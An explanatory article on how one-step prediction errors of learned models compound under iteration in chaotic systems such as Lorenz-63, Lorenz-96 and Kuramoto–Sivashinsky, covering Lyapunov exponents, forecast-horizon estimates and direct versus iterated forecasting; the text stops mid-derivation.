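# How small prediction errors grow when a learned one-step model is iterated over a chaotic system

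## Chaos, one-step models and rollouts

A one-step model is a function, learned from data, that takes the state of a system at one time and estimates its state a fixed interval later. Feeding each estimate back in as the next input produces a forecast of any length, called a rollout. Researchers use rollouts to forecast turbulent fluids, flame fronts and the weather. Many of these systems are chaotic, which means that two almost identical states grow apart exponentially fast until they are no more alike than two states picked at random. Since a learned model gets each step slightly wrong, its rollout stays close to the true trajectory for only a limited time. Part of this limit is due to the system's chaos and would apply to any forecast made with imperfect knowledge of the present state. The rest is due to the model's own errors, and better training might remove it.

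### States, trajectories and the one-step map

The state of a system is a list of numbers that fixes its whole future. For a pendulum an angle and a speed will do; for the atmosphere the list would have to give wind, temperature, pressure and humidity everywhere at once. With d numbers in the list, each state is a point in a space of d dimensions, and as the system evolves the point travels along a curve, its trajectory. The systems in question here are deterministic, so exactly one trajectory passes through each point. Sampling a trajectory at a fixed time step Δt turns it into a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a single function F, the one-step map, links each state to the next:

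xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ)

When the governing equations are known, a numerical solver can compute F. Edward Lorenz (1963) used one in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* to advance a small model of convection in steps of 0.01 time units. A learned one-step model replaces the solver with a function fitted to data.

### Chaos in the Lorenz system

Lorenz's model has three variables and describes a layer of fluid warmed from below. The variable x is proportional to the intensity of the convection, y to the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z to the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. The equations are

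dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz

and the standard parameters, which go back to the 1963 paper, are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. Steady convection becomes unstable at about ρ = 24.74, so the standard value lies only a little way into the unsteady range.

A numerical solution spirals outward around one of the two points that represent steady convection, then crosses over and spirals around the other, switching back and forth at intervals with no apparent pattern. Lorenz noticed that the trajectory changes sides once the maximum of z in a loop exceeds about 38.5. Two trajectories that start almost together loop side by side, gradually moving apart, until z peaks just above that value in one and just below it in the other. Only the first then changes sides, and after that the two trajectories are largely unrelated. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa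 and Özalp, 2026) plots such a pair, with starting points (20, 1, 10) and (20.1, 1, 10).

A deterministic system is chaotic when its states stay within bounds while neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially. Lorenz gave a general reason to expect instability in any bounded system that never repeats itself, even approximately. Once its transients have died away, a bounded trajectory must eventually return very close to a state it has already passed through. If the trajectory were stable, it would then stay close to its earlier path and approximately repeat it for ever. This argument does not give the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, which a forecaster needs to know.

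Trajectories that start well away from the two spirals soon join them. A system's attractor is the set of states on which it settles in the long run, and a trajectory that reaches the attractor stays there. The Lorenz attractor is extremely thin because a small blob of starting states, though it stretches in one direction, shrinks in volume exponentially at the rate σ + 1 + β = 41/3 per time unit. After one loop, which takes about 0.7 time units, only 0.00007 of the volume is left. Lorenz concluded that what looks like a pair of merging surfaces is an infinite stack of sheets with no volume. Long trajectories visit each part of the attractor with the same frequency wherever they start. These frequencies make up the system's invariant measure, and they remain predictable even when the trajectory itself does not.

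### Lyapunov exponents and the Jacobian

The Lyapunov exponent puts a number on the separation. Let δ(0) be a displacement of the starting state and δ(t) the gap between the two trajectories at time t. For infinitesimally small displacements, the largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ₁ = lim (t → ∞) (1/t) ln( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| )

or in words, the long-run average exponential rate at which close trajectories separate. "The Lyapunov exponent" without further qualification means this one. If it is negative, disturbances die out and the system comes to rest. Zero indicates a periodic cycle, and a positive value, in practice, chaos. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ₁, the time in which a small error grows on average by a factor of e, about 2.7.

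Magri and colleagues describe a way to estimate the exponent just by running the system. They run it until it reaches the attractor, add a random perturbation of size 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ to a copy of the state, run both versions on, and plot the logarithm of the distance between them against time. Part of the plot rises in a straight line, whose slope estimates the exponent. Ten perturbations of the Lorenz system gave an average slope of 0.929. Their more careful calculation, which follows infinitesimal displacements, gave 0.905, and Sprott (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, obtained 0.9056. An exponent of about 0.91 gives a Lyapunov time of 1.10 time units, or 110 of Lorenz's steps.

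All of these figures are numerical estimates. *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) lists the exact value as unknown and credits a computer-aided proof by the mathematician Warwick Tucker with showing that the exponent is positive. The estimates differ only slightly, but the difference can matter because it changes the Lyapunov time, the unit in which people report results. In *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs*, Nayanananda and Xie (2026) use an exponent of 0.866, although their own estimate from data is 0.907. A forecast that lasts 5 time units is 4.3 Lyapunov times long with the first value and 4.5 with the second.

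A displacement can point in any direction, and some directions stretch while others shrink. To keep track of them one needs the Jacobian of the one-step map. This is the d × d matrix J(x) whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th output with respect to the j-th input. For a small displacement δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + J(x)δ

so multiplication by the Jacobian carries a small error one step forward. The product of the Jacobians along a long trajectory turns a tiny sphere of starting errors into an ellipsoid. The average exponential growth rates of the ellipsoid's axes are the d Lyapunov exponents, and in order of size they form the Lyapunov spectrum.

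Sprott gives the Lyapunov exponents of the Lorenz system as 0.906, 0 and −14.572. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) explains that the first exponent measures sensitivity to the starting state and the third measures contraction onto the attractor. The zero exponent corresponds to displacements along the trajectory, which put one copy of the system slightly ahead of the other on the same path. The three exponents add up to −13.67, which agrees with the shrinkage rate of 41/3 that Lorenz derived directly from his equations.

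These exponents are averages over an infinitely long time, but forecasts are finite. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent gives the growth rate over a limited window τ from one starting state. It equals (1/τ) ln s, where s is the largest factor by which any infinitesimal displacement of that state grows over the window. Nayanananda and Xie computed it at 4,000 points of the Lorenz attractor for a window of half a Lyapunov time. The standard deviation was 75% of the mean, and at 0.2% of the points no displacement had grown by the end of the window. Two forecasts of the same system by the same model can therefore differ greatly in accuracy only because they start from different states.

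### Training on true states, running on predicted ones

A one-step model learns from pairs of consecutive states, taken from a long record sampled at intervals of Δt. In each pair, the first state xₙ is the input and the next state xₙ₊₁ is the target output. Training adjusts the parameters of a function F̂, now usually a neural network, to minimize the average squared difference between F̂(xₙ) and xₙ₊₁. The one-step error is the difference between the model's prediction from a true state and the true next state.

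Lillekjendlie, Kugiumtzis and Christophersen (1994), in *Chaotic time series Part II*, use the logistic map, xₖ₊₁ = 4xₖ(1 − xₖ), as an example. Its output looks like noise and has the autocorrelation of white noise, so linear methods cannot predict it. But twenty pairs are enough to reveal a parabola when each value is plotted against the previous one. They also note that chaotic data have an advantage for training. A long enough record passes close to every part of the attractor, so a new state on the attractor is never far from one in the training set.

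The record often covers only one or a few of the system's variables. A standard remedy is to treat a vector of the last m measurements as the state. Floris Takens proved that this works for almost all systems if m is at least 2D + 1, where D is the dimension of the attractor. Many neural networks have memory built in. *Deconstructing Recurrence, Attention, and Gating* (Heidenreich, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos, 2024) writes the general case as a function that takes the current observation and a history and returns the next observation and an updated history. The history is an internal vector in a recurrent network and a window of past observations in a transformer. The observation and the history together serve as the state, so the model is still a one-step map.

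In use, the model receives a true state once, at the start. After that it runs on its own output:

x̂₁ = F̂(x₀),  x̂₂ = F̂(x̂₁),  x̂₃ = F̂(x̂₂), …

The rollout error at step n is the difference between the predicted state x̂ₙ and the true state xₙ. Magri and colleagues use the engineering terms "open loop" for prediction in which every input comes from the data, and "closed loop" for prediction in which the model's own outputs are fed back as inputs.

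From the second step on, the model starts from a slightly wrong state, and the chaotic dynamics would amplify that error even if every later step were perfect. That state also generally lies off the attractor, because the attractor has no volume, and the training pairs contain no information about the dynamics there. The true Lorenz equations would pull the state back within a fraction of a loop, but a good fit to the training pairs does not guarantee that F̂ will do the same.

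### From Lorenz's tent to neural networks

Lorenz sketched the method in his 1963 paper. He plotted each maximum of z against the next and found that the points fell on a single tent-shaped curve. He remarked that an investigator who did not know the equations could forecast later maxima by applying the curve repeatedly. He added that the accuracy would depend on how exact the curve was (model error) and how well one had observed the initial values (initial error), the two things that still limit a rollout.

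Lillekjendlie and colleagues date research on predicting chaotic time series to 1987. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting chaotic time series*, rebuilt the state from delayed measurements and learned the map by local approximation, using what had followed similar states in the past. They tried it on the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on an earlier value, and on data from thermal convection and Taylor–Couette flow, the flow between rotating cylinders. Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber trained feedforward neural networks on chaotic series in the same year. By 1994, Lillekjendlie and colleagues had counted more than fifty articles, on methods ranging from polynomials and nearest neighbours to small neural networks, which were slow to train.

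Recurrent networks came next, and Heidenreich and colleagues date their first use on the dynamics of physical systems to 1997. Scarce computing power held them back for years, as did gradients that vanished or exploded when training on long sequences. Gated designs such as the long short-term memory network eased the gradient problem. Echo state networks avoid it by keeping a large random recurrent network fixed and training only a linear output layer, which amounts to solving one system of linear equations. Neural surrogates for partial differential equations came later. These networks advance an entire field, such as the velocity of a fluid, by one time step. Learned global weather models do the same for the atmosphere.

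### The test systems

Most experiments use a handful of standard systems. The three-variable Lorenz system, usually under the name Lorenz-63, is the smallest of them.

Lorenz-96 has any number of variables on a ring, like the values of some weather quantity around a circle of latitude. In its one-scale form each variable obeys

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) − xᵢ + f

with the forcing f usually set to 8. The two-scale form attaches to each of these slow variables a group of small, fast ones. An experimenter can then withhold the fast variables from the model, which imitates the small-scale weather that a forecasting grid does not resolve.

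The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, ∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴, describes how a quantity u changes over time along a line of length L whose ends join. It arose partly from the theory of flame fronts. The second-derivative term makes disturbances grow, the fourth-derivative term damps those with the shortest wavelengths, and the nonlinear term transfers energy between scales. The number of positive Lyapunov exponents increases with L.

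The exponents in the table come from Sprott for Lorenz-63, from *A Systematic Exploration of Reservoir Computing for Forecasting Complex Spatiotemporal Dynamics* (2022) for the two smaller versions of Lorenz-96, and from Nayanananda and Xie for the other two rows.

| System | Size | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Lyapunov time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | 3 variables | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Lorenz-96, one-scale | 5 variables | 0.4 | 2.5 |
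| Lorenz-96, one-scale | 10 variables | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Lorenz-96, one-scale | 40 variables | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, L = 22 | 64 grid points | 0.057 | 17.5 |

Each system has its own unit of time, so the 17.5 in the last row does not mean that the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is sixteen times as predictable as Lorenz-63. Researchers therefore usually measure a forecast's valid prediction time, which is how long it stays accurate, in Lyapunov times.

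AI weather models are a large-scale example of iterated one-step models. Most learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which combines past observations with a physical forecast model into an hourly record of the global atmosphere since 1940. Depending on the model, one step covers between 1 and 24 hours, so a ten-day forecast takes between 10 and 240 steps. The "true" trajectory, taken from ERA5, is itself an estimate. A single Lyapunov time also describes the atmosphere poorly, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow far faster than errors in the large weather systems around them.

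## How one-step errors grow under iteration

At each step of a rollout, the model adds a new error, and the dynamics stretch, shrink and rotate the existing error. A single equation describes both effects and gives the growth of the rollout error and an estimate of how long a forecast stays accurate.

### The error recursion

Let eₙ = x̂ₙ − xₙ be the rollout error after n steps, a vector with one entry for each variable. The next predicted state is F̂(x̂ₙ) and the next true state is F(xₙ), so

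eₙ₊₁ = F̂(x̂ₙ) − F(xₙ)

Adding and subtracting F̂(xₙ), the model's prediction from the true state, splits the right-hand side in two:

eₙ₊₁ = [F̂(x̂ₙ) − F̂(xₙ)] + [F̂(xₙ) − F(xₙ)]

The second bracket is the one-step error at the true state xₙ. Call it dₙ₊₁, since it enters at step n + 1. The first bracket compares the model's outputs for two inputs that differ by eₙ. If eₙ is small, this difference is the model's Jacobian Ĵ(xₙ) times eₙ, apart from a remainder proportional to the square of the error. Hence

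eₙ₊₁ ≈ Ĵ(xₙ)eₙ + dₙ₊₁

The new error equals the Jacobian times the old error, plus a fresh one-step error. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, derive this recursion for neural networks and point out that ordinary training and validation control only the fresh error. Researchers rarely examine the Jacobian, which determines how the old error changes.

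One can also add and subtract F(x̂ₙ). The recursion then contains the true system's Jacobian and the one-step error at x̂ₙ, the state the rollout has reached. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this form for a model that takes an agent's actions as a second input. Its advantage is that the amplification depends only on the true system. But the one-step error must now be small at predicted states, which generally lie off the attractor, and a test on true states does not measure it there. If a model fits the data well but has a badly wrong Jacobian, the same rollout error appears as strong amplification in the first form, and in the second as one-step errors that increase as the rollout drifts away from the data.

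Applying the recursion again and again, with Ĵ₀ short for Ĵ(x₀) and so on, gives

e₁ ≈ Ĵ₀e₀ + d₁

e₂ ≈ Ĵ₁Ĵ₀e₀ + Ĵ₁d₁ + d₂

e₃ ≈ Ĵ₂Ĵ₁Ĵ₀e₀ + Ĵ₂Ĵ₁d₁ + Ĵ₂d₂ + d₃

and after n steps

eₙ ≈ (Ĵₙ₋₁ ⋯ Ĵ₀)e₀ + Σₖ (Ĵₙ₋₁ ⋯ Ĵₖ)dₖ

where k runs from 1 to n and the last term is simply dₙ. Each one-step error passes through the Jacobians of all the later steps, so the earliest errors have the most time to grow. The terms are vectors and can cancel as well as reinforce one another. For that reason, as *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) notes for a model with linear dynamics, the rollout error need not increase at every step.

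### Growing, neutral and contracting directions

The products of Jacobians in this sum are the same kind that define the Lyapunov exponents, which for Lorenz-63 are 0.906, 0 and −14.572. If an error starts with equal components along the three Lyapunov directions, then after one Lyapunov time the first component has grown by a factor of 2.7, the second is unchanged, and the third has shrunk by a factor of about ten million. After five Lyapunov times, the first is about 150 times as large as the second. So an error soon points almost entirely along the fastest-growing direction, whatever its initial direction. The only exceptions are errors with no component in the fastest-growing direction, but a model that makes a new error at every step will soon make one that has such a component. The fastest-growing direction varies from place to place on the attractor.

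Errors in the contracting direction persist because the model adds new ones at each step. With a step of 0.01 time units, the Lorenz system multiplies the existing error in this direction by exp(−0.146), or 0.86, at each step. If the model adds an error of size ε every time, the total levels off at ε/(1 − 0.86), or about 7ε, where each step removes as much error as the model adds. In the neutral direction, which runs along the trajectory, errors neither shrink nor grow, so n errors of size ε add up to at most nε.

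Berry and Das (2022), in *Learning theory for dynamical systems*, prove a general bound on the growth of accumulated error. Up to an arbitrarily small margin, the error's growth rate is at most the Lyapunov exponent along a direction where that exponent is positive, and at most zero along a direction where it is negative, so only the directions with positive exponents matter in the long run.

Over a few steps, an error can grow even if it eventually shrinks. Consider a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeated multiplication eventually shrinks any error toward zero. But the first multiplication turns the error (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long, and after four steps the error is still about five times its original length. Matrices that behave like this are called non-normal, and according to Ainslie and colleagues, the Jacobians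 of neural networks are typically non-normal. For such matrices, eigenvalues or Lyapunov exponents alone don't predict how errors grow early in a rollout, because that growth also depends on the error's direction.

### One growth factor instead of many matrices

For a simple estimate one can replace the matrices by a single number. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch an error, let ε be the largest one-step error, and from here on let eₙ stand for the length of the rollout error. Since the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths,

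eₙ₊₁ ≤ L eₙ + ε

Iterating this gives a geometric series:

eₙ ≤ Lⁿe₀ + ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = Lⁿe₀ + ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, reviews this derivation and, for a chaotic system, sets L to the average growth over one step, exp(λΔt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Once Lⁿ is much larger than 1, the result simplifies to

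eₙ ≲ Lⁿ(e₀ + ε/(L − 1)),  with L = exp(λΔt)

The inequality is guaranteed to hold when L takes its largest possible value, so it uses ≤. Replacing L with exp(λΔt) gives an estimate for typical conditions, written with ≲, and forecast errors from some starting states can exceed it.

When the time step is short, 1/(L − 1) is close to 1/(λΔt), the number of steps in a Lyapunov time. The term ε/(L − 1) is therefore close to the sum of the one-step errors made in one Lyapunov time. An initial error of that size would produce about the same final error as all the one-step errors of a long rollout combined. Later errors contribute little because they have less time to grow. If all the one-step errors have the same size and direction, those from the first Lyapunov time account for 63% of the final error, and those from the first three for 95%.

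At the start of a rollout, the error grows roughly linearly before it becomes exponential. While n is well below the number of steps in a Lyapunov time, the sum in the brackets is close to n, so the error is roughly nε. Ainslie and colleagues derive the same linear law for the early rollout of models whose Jacobian is close to the identity matrix.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecast counts as good until its error reaches a threshold η. Setting Lⁿ(e₀ + ε/(L − 1)) equal to η and solving for the time T = nΔt gives the horizon

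T ≈ (1/λ) ln( η / (e₀ + cε) ),  with c = 1/(L − 1)

The forecast horizon grows logarithmically as the one-step error ε shrinks. With no initial error, each tenfold cut in ε adds ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times to the horizon. Extending the horizon from five Lyapunov times to ten requires a one-step error about 150 times smaller.

Conventional numerical solvers provide the best test of this rule, because they are also imperfect one-step maps, with a rounding error that depends on the number of digits they carry. Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, found that small errors in Lorenz-63 grow on average as 10^(0.388T), or exp(0.893T), which is close to the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent. They concluded that each digit of precision keeps the solution accurate for about 2.5 time units, or 2.3 Lyapunov times. The usual 16 digits are enough to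 reach time 40. Lorenz ran his computation to time 60 with about six digits, which are enough for only 15 time units by this estimate, or 25 by a closer one. To reach time 1,000, Kehlet and Logg used 420 digits and a method of order 200.

Gross tested the rule on learned models that predict the next state as a polynomial in the state variables. Raising the polynomial's maximum degree makes the one-step error smaller. On the Halvorsen system, another chaotic system with three variables, the horizon grew in proportion to the decrease in the logarithm of the training error, as the formula requires. The horizon and the training error both stopped improving when the error reached the accuracy of the simulated data, about 10⁻¹³. Gross repeated the experiment on Lorenz-63 and two other systems.

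The initial error adds to cε in the formula, so the larger of the two mainly determines the horizon. A forecaster who knows the starting state to a thousandth of the signal's size, has a model with cε = 0.00011 and accepts errors up to 0.3 can expect a horizon of 5.6 Lyapunov times. A perfect model would extend this to 5.7.

A small one-step error does not guarantee a long forecast. Gross also trained a purely linear model on the Halvorsen system, with the last 150 states as input. Its training error was about 10⁻⁷, which would give a horizon of more than ten Lyapunov times under the formula with the system's own exponent, but the actual horizon was close to zero. The model predicts one step very well by extrapolating smoothly along the recent path, but no linear rule can reproduce the nonlinear dynamics. In Gross's version of the recursion, L is the true system's growth factor plus a second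 number that measures how quickly the model's error changes from one state to another. The horizon formula holds with the system's exponent only if this second number is small.

### A worked example for Lorenz-63

Take a model of Lorenz-63 with a step of 0.01 time units and a one-step error of one millionth of the signal's size. The starting state is exact, and the forecast fails when its error reaches 0.3 of the signal's size. With λ = 0.906, the growth factor per step is L = exp(0.00906) = 1.0091, and c = 1/(L − 1) = 110. If the one-step errors always add up, the horizon is

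ln( 0.3 / (110 × 10⁻⁶) ) = ln 2,730 = 7.9 Lyapunov times

This is 8.7 time units, or about 870 steps.

One-step errors that vary at random and independently of one another partly cancel. Their squares then add on average, as in a random walk:

average of eₙ² = ε²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²ⁿ⁻²) ≈ ε²L²ⁿ/(L² − 1)

The factor in front of εLⁿ is now 1/√(L² − 1) = 7.4 in place of 110, and the horizon is 10.6 Lyapunov times.

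A third calculation, common because it is short, treats the one-step error as a single error at the start that grows as εLⁿ. Vejendla (2025) uses it in *Learning to Predict Chaos* to estimate the horizon as (1/λ) ln(η/ε). In the example, this gives 12.6 Lyapunov times.

| How the one-step errors combine | Rollout error after n steps | Horizon in Lyapunov times | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
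| They always add up | 110 εLⁿ | 7.9 | 870 |
| They are random and independent | 7.4 εLⁿ | 10.6 | 1,170 |
| There is only one, at the start | εLⁿ | 12.6 | 1,390 |

The growth rate is the same in all three rows, and only the factor multiplying εLⁿ differs. The other two horizons are therefore shorter than the one in the last row by fixed amounts, ln 110 = 4.7 and ln 7.4 = 2.0 Lyapunov times, which a more accurate model would not reduce. The short formula is correct for a model that makes one error and is perfect from then on, but it overestimates the horizon by up to 60% for a model that errs at each of the 110 steps in a Lyapunov time.

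Which of the first two rows is more accurate depends on where the errors come from. Rounding errors behave like random numbers. If they are independent, their total effect should grow as 1/√Δt as the time step shrinks, whereas errors that always add up would give 1/Δt. Kehlet and Logg measured exponents of Δt between −0.47 and −0.50 for four solvers on Lorenz-63, close to the −0.5 expected for independent errors.

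A deterministic network, however, makes the same error each time it receives the same state and, if it is smooth, nearly the same error at neighbouring states. The Lorenz system does not move far in 0.01 time units, so successive errors should reinforce one another for a while. Over a whole loop, which takes about 70 steps, they may change direction and partly cancel. A typical network would then fall between the first two rows.

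In Gross's experiment on the Halvorsen system, the horizon followed (1/λ) ln(C/ε), with a fitted C of about 0.001. For the step length and threshold used, C would be about 0.0008 if the errors always added up and 0.04 if they were independent. The fit is only good to an order of magnitude, but it clearly favours errors that add up.

### Systems without chaos

In a system that is periodic, or that conserves energy without being chaotic, the growth factor L is 1 and the recursion becomes eₙ₊₁ ≤ eₙ + ε. The error after n steps is at most e₀ + nε, so it grows at most linearly with time. With the numbers from the worked example, the forecast would last at least 300,000 steps, compared with 870 for Lorenz-63. Improving the model also extends the forecast far more than it does in a chaotic system. A tenfold cut in ε makes the horizon ten times as long if the errors add up in the same direction,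 and a hundred times as long if they are independent, because independent errors accumulate like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

If L is less than 1, the dynamics damp old errors, and the rollout error levels off at ε/(1 − L), which is 100ε for L = 0.99. If this limit is below the threshold, the forecast never fails.

Berry and Das tested a case with L = 1, a steady rotation in two angles, for which all Lyapunov exponents are zero. As they expected, the error of the iterated forecasts grew more slowly than any exponential.

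In *Small Models, Strong Priors*, Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026) use the geometric sum to explain a similar contrast among neural solvers for partial differential equations. They compared small networks with much larger ones on eight benchmarks. Their network with 9.5 million parameters had an average rank of 1.94 for a single step, second only to a model with 1.2 billion, but its average rank worsened to 3.00 over steps 21 to 60. The small networks kept their lead over long rollouts on two non-chaotic benchmarks dominated by waves, but their rollouts diverged on a convection benchmark dominated by fine structures. This pattern fits the theory, but the architecture also suits waves particularly well, so L is not the only possible explanation.

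Sankaran and colleagues also argue that on a chaotic system, no training can push L below exp(λΔt) for a model that reproduces the dynamics. A model that always predicted the average state would have L = 0 and would never amplify errors, but its one-step error would be as large as the signal's variation. Between these extremes, a model can have a somewhat smaller L if its ε is somewhat larger.

### Berry and Das's theorem on iterated forecasts

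The argument with a single growth factor is crude because it treats all states and directions alike. Berry and Das make two assumptions and prove a result (Theorem 8) that uses the actual products of Jacobians instead.

1. The true system is a continuously differentiable map with an ergodic invariant measure of compact support. Ergodic means that almost every long trajectory reproduces this measure. Compact support means, in practice, that the attractor is bounded.
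2. The model has an internal vector, such as a list of past measurements or the state of a recurrent network, that is different for every state of the system. A known rule updates this vector from its present value and the latest measurement.

The remaining step is to learn the function that maps the internal vector to the next measurement. Berry and Das approximate it by the best fit from a finite-dimensional linear family of functions. Let δ, the typical one-step error, be the root-mean-square error of this fit over the attractor.

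The theorem first states that, as δ goes to zero, the rollout error approaches the solution of a linear recursion like the one derived above. Its second part gives the growth rate. For a given starting state and any margin s > 0, however small, there is a constant C such that

rollout error after n steps ≤ C δ exp(n(λ₁ + s))

for large n. Here λ₁ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, counted per step, of the products of the learned model's Jacobians, and C depends on the starting state and on s. The third part extends the bound to the root-mean-square error over all starting states, with a constant that depends only on s. For this the system must have what Berry and Das call L² Pesin sets. Some starting states amplify errors far more than the average rate suggests before the average takes hold, and each state has a factor that measures this excess. The condition is that the square of the factor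 has a finite average over the attractor. Few results are available on which systems satisfy it.

The theorem confirms the form of the simple estimate, in which the error is proportional to the one-step error times an exponential. It does not give a prediction horizon, because C is unknown. Its exponent is also that of the learned model, which may have spurious exponents that the true system lacks. Berry and Das note that the bound is not tight and that the full Lyapunov spectrum gives a better one.

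They compared the bound with forecasts of Lorenz-63 by a recurrent network and by a regression on past measurements. On a logarithmic plot, a straight line with the slope of the true system, 0.9056Δt per step, stays above the error curves if it is placed high enough, although the errors at first rise more steeply than the line. Staying above the curves is a weak test, because the error is bounded as long as a rollout stays on or near the attractor, and any rising exponential eventually exceeds a bounded quantity. The theorem is informative only while n is large and the error is still small, a range that widens as δ decreases.

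Berry and Das conclude from the theorem that a richer family of functions can reduce δ by fitting the data more closely, but can also raise λ₁ and so shorten the forecast. This is because λ₁ depends on the Jacobian, which is made up of the model's slopes. Two functions can differ by less than a millionth everywhere and still have very different slopes if one of them oscillates fast enough.

### Why worst-case bounds are too pessimistic

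A guaranteed error bound needs a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast two states can separate anywhere on the attractor and in any direction. For the Lorenz equations, Kehlet and Logg computed a value of about 33 per time unit. Errors can then grow by a factor of at most exp(33T) over time T. For a solver with sixteen digits, this bound guarantees accuracy only until time 1.1, but any standard solver follows the true solution to time 25. In the worked example, the same constant gives L = exp(0.33) = 1.39 and a guaranteed horizon of 35 steps, a third of a Lyapunov time.

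The constant is 36 times the Lyapunov exponent, for three reasons. First, it is the maximum over all states, and a trajectory spends little time near the worst of them. *Multi-Adaptive Galerkin Methods for ODEs II* (2012) shows that errors in the Lorenz system sometimes grow very rapidly, as at the first change of sides at time 18 in its example, but at other times grow slowly or shrink, so the average rate is moderate. Second, the constant is also a maximum over directions, but an error's direction depends on earlier steps and is seldom the one that the next Jacobian stretches most. Third, the constant measures how fast a displacement changes, so it counts rapid contraction as much as rapid growth.

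The same problem arises with learned models. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), which studies networks that predict compressed images for planning, reports that the largest stretching factor of the Jacobian varies substantially with the state, so a single L cannot describe every step. *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) uses the uniform bound only as a conservative envelope and multiplies the Jacobians along each trajectory to explain how particular rollouts behave.

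### Where the linear picture ends

The analysis so far assumes that each step multiplies the existing error by the Jacobian. This neglects a remainder proportional to the square of the error, which therefore grows relative to the linear term as the error grows. As a rule of thumb, the remainder is a correction of around one per cent when the error is one per cent of the signal's size, and is no longer small when the error reaches thirty per cent. In the worked example with errors that always add up, the rollout error stays below one per cent of the signal for the first 4.5 Lyapunov times. The linear calculation is reliable for that period and becomes rougher over the remaining 3.4. All later Jacobians also multiply each remainder, just as they multiply one-step errors.

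*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* measured this effect by comparing the actual rollout error with a reconstruction from one-step errors and Jacobians. The part of the error that the reconstruction did not explain grew with rollout length.

For Lorenz-63, the approximation fails when the forecast and the truth are far apart. The equations contain no products of more than two variables, so the gap between two trajectories obeys a linear equation exactly if one evaluates the Jacobian halfway between the two states, as Kehlet and Logg do in their analysis. While the states are close together, the halfway point is almost on the true trajectory, and the exponents of the attractor apply. Once the forecast and the truth circle opposite spirals, the halfway point lies in the space between them, where those exponents no longer apply. The gap also cannot exceed the width of the attractor, so exponential growth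 has to give way to saturation. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 would avoid most of the range where the approximation fails and shorten every horizon in the table by only 1.1 Lyapunov times.

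## Step length, and forecasting the target time directly

Errors accumulate in an iterated forecast, or rollout, because the model runs on its own output. One way to avoid this is to forecast the target time directly. For example, a model trained on pairs of states five days apart can forecast the weather five days ahead in a single step. Its input is always a true state, and its one model error has no later steps in which to grow. The early work on chaotic time series nevertheless favoured iterated forecasts, because a map that spans a long interval is much harder to learn.

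### What each model has to learn

The map from the present state to the state n steps later is F applied n times, written Fⁿ. An iterated forecast uses one model of F for every lead time, while a direct forecast needs a separate model of Fⁿ for each n. Direct forecasts are still subject to chaos, because the true Fⁿ stretches a small error in the starting state by about exp(λT) over a lead time T, and an accurate model of Fⁿ must do the same.

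Lillekjendlie and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by plotting the logistic map next to its second, fourth and sixth iterates. The map has one peak, and each additional application doubles the number, so the sixth iterate has 32, although six steps are only 4.2 Lyapunov times. Twenty pairs of consecutive values are enough to show the parabola's shape, and applying the parabola six times gives an almost perfect forecast. But if the values in each pair are six steps apart, at least 12 of the 32 peaks have no data point among the twenty pairs.

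Stretching and folding have the same effect in the Lorenz system. Small errors grow about 150-fold in five Lyapunov times, so states from a patch less than a hundredth of the attractor's width can end up almost anywhere on it. A direct model for that lead time has to represent this variation within every such patch. Where it can't do so, training on squared errors makes it predict the average of the possible outcomes.

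The averaging is explicit in a direct method that *Predicting chaotic time series with a partial model* (Hamilton, Berry and Sauer, 2015) applies to Lorenz-63. To forecast y a time T ahead, the method finds the ten past moments most like the present one and averages the values of y at T after each. For short T the ten futures are still close together, but for long T they are scattered over the attractor. A denser record helps because it contains closer matches. Hamilton and colleagues assumed they knew only the equation for y, and used it to fill in a record sampled every 0.2 time units with values every 0.02. Direct forecasts from the fuller record were better at all the short lead times they tried.

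### How fast the two errors grow

Farmer and Sidorowich estimated the forecast error in their 1987 letter on local approximation. Abarbanel's *Tools for Analyzing Observed Chaotic Data* (1995) gives scaling laws for the error of both iterated and direct forecasts. These laws apply to a model that fits a polynomial of degree q to the recorded states nearest to the present one.

Suppose the record contains N states on an attractor of dimension D, and measure distances in units of the attractor's size. The nearest recorded state is then typically at a distance of about N^(−1/D). A polynomial of degree q misses the true function by roughly this distance to the power q + 1, multiplied by the function's (q + 1)-th derivative. For the one-step map F, this derivative is a fixed number. For Fⁿ, each differentiation brings in another factor of exp(λT), because the map stretches small distances by that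 amount. Leaving out constants, the errors at lead time T are

iterated: N^(−(q+1)/D) · exp(λT)

direct: N^(−(q+1)/D) · exp((q + 1)λT)

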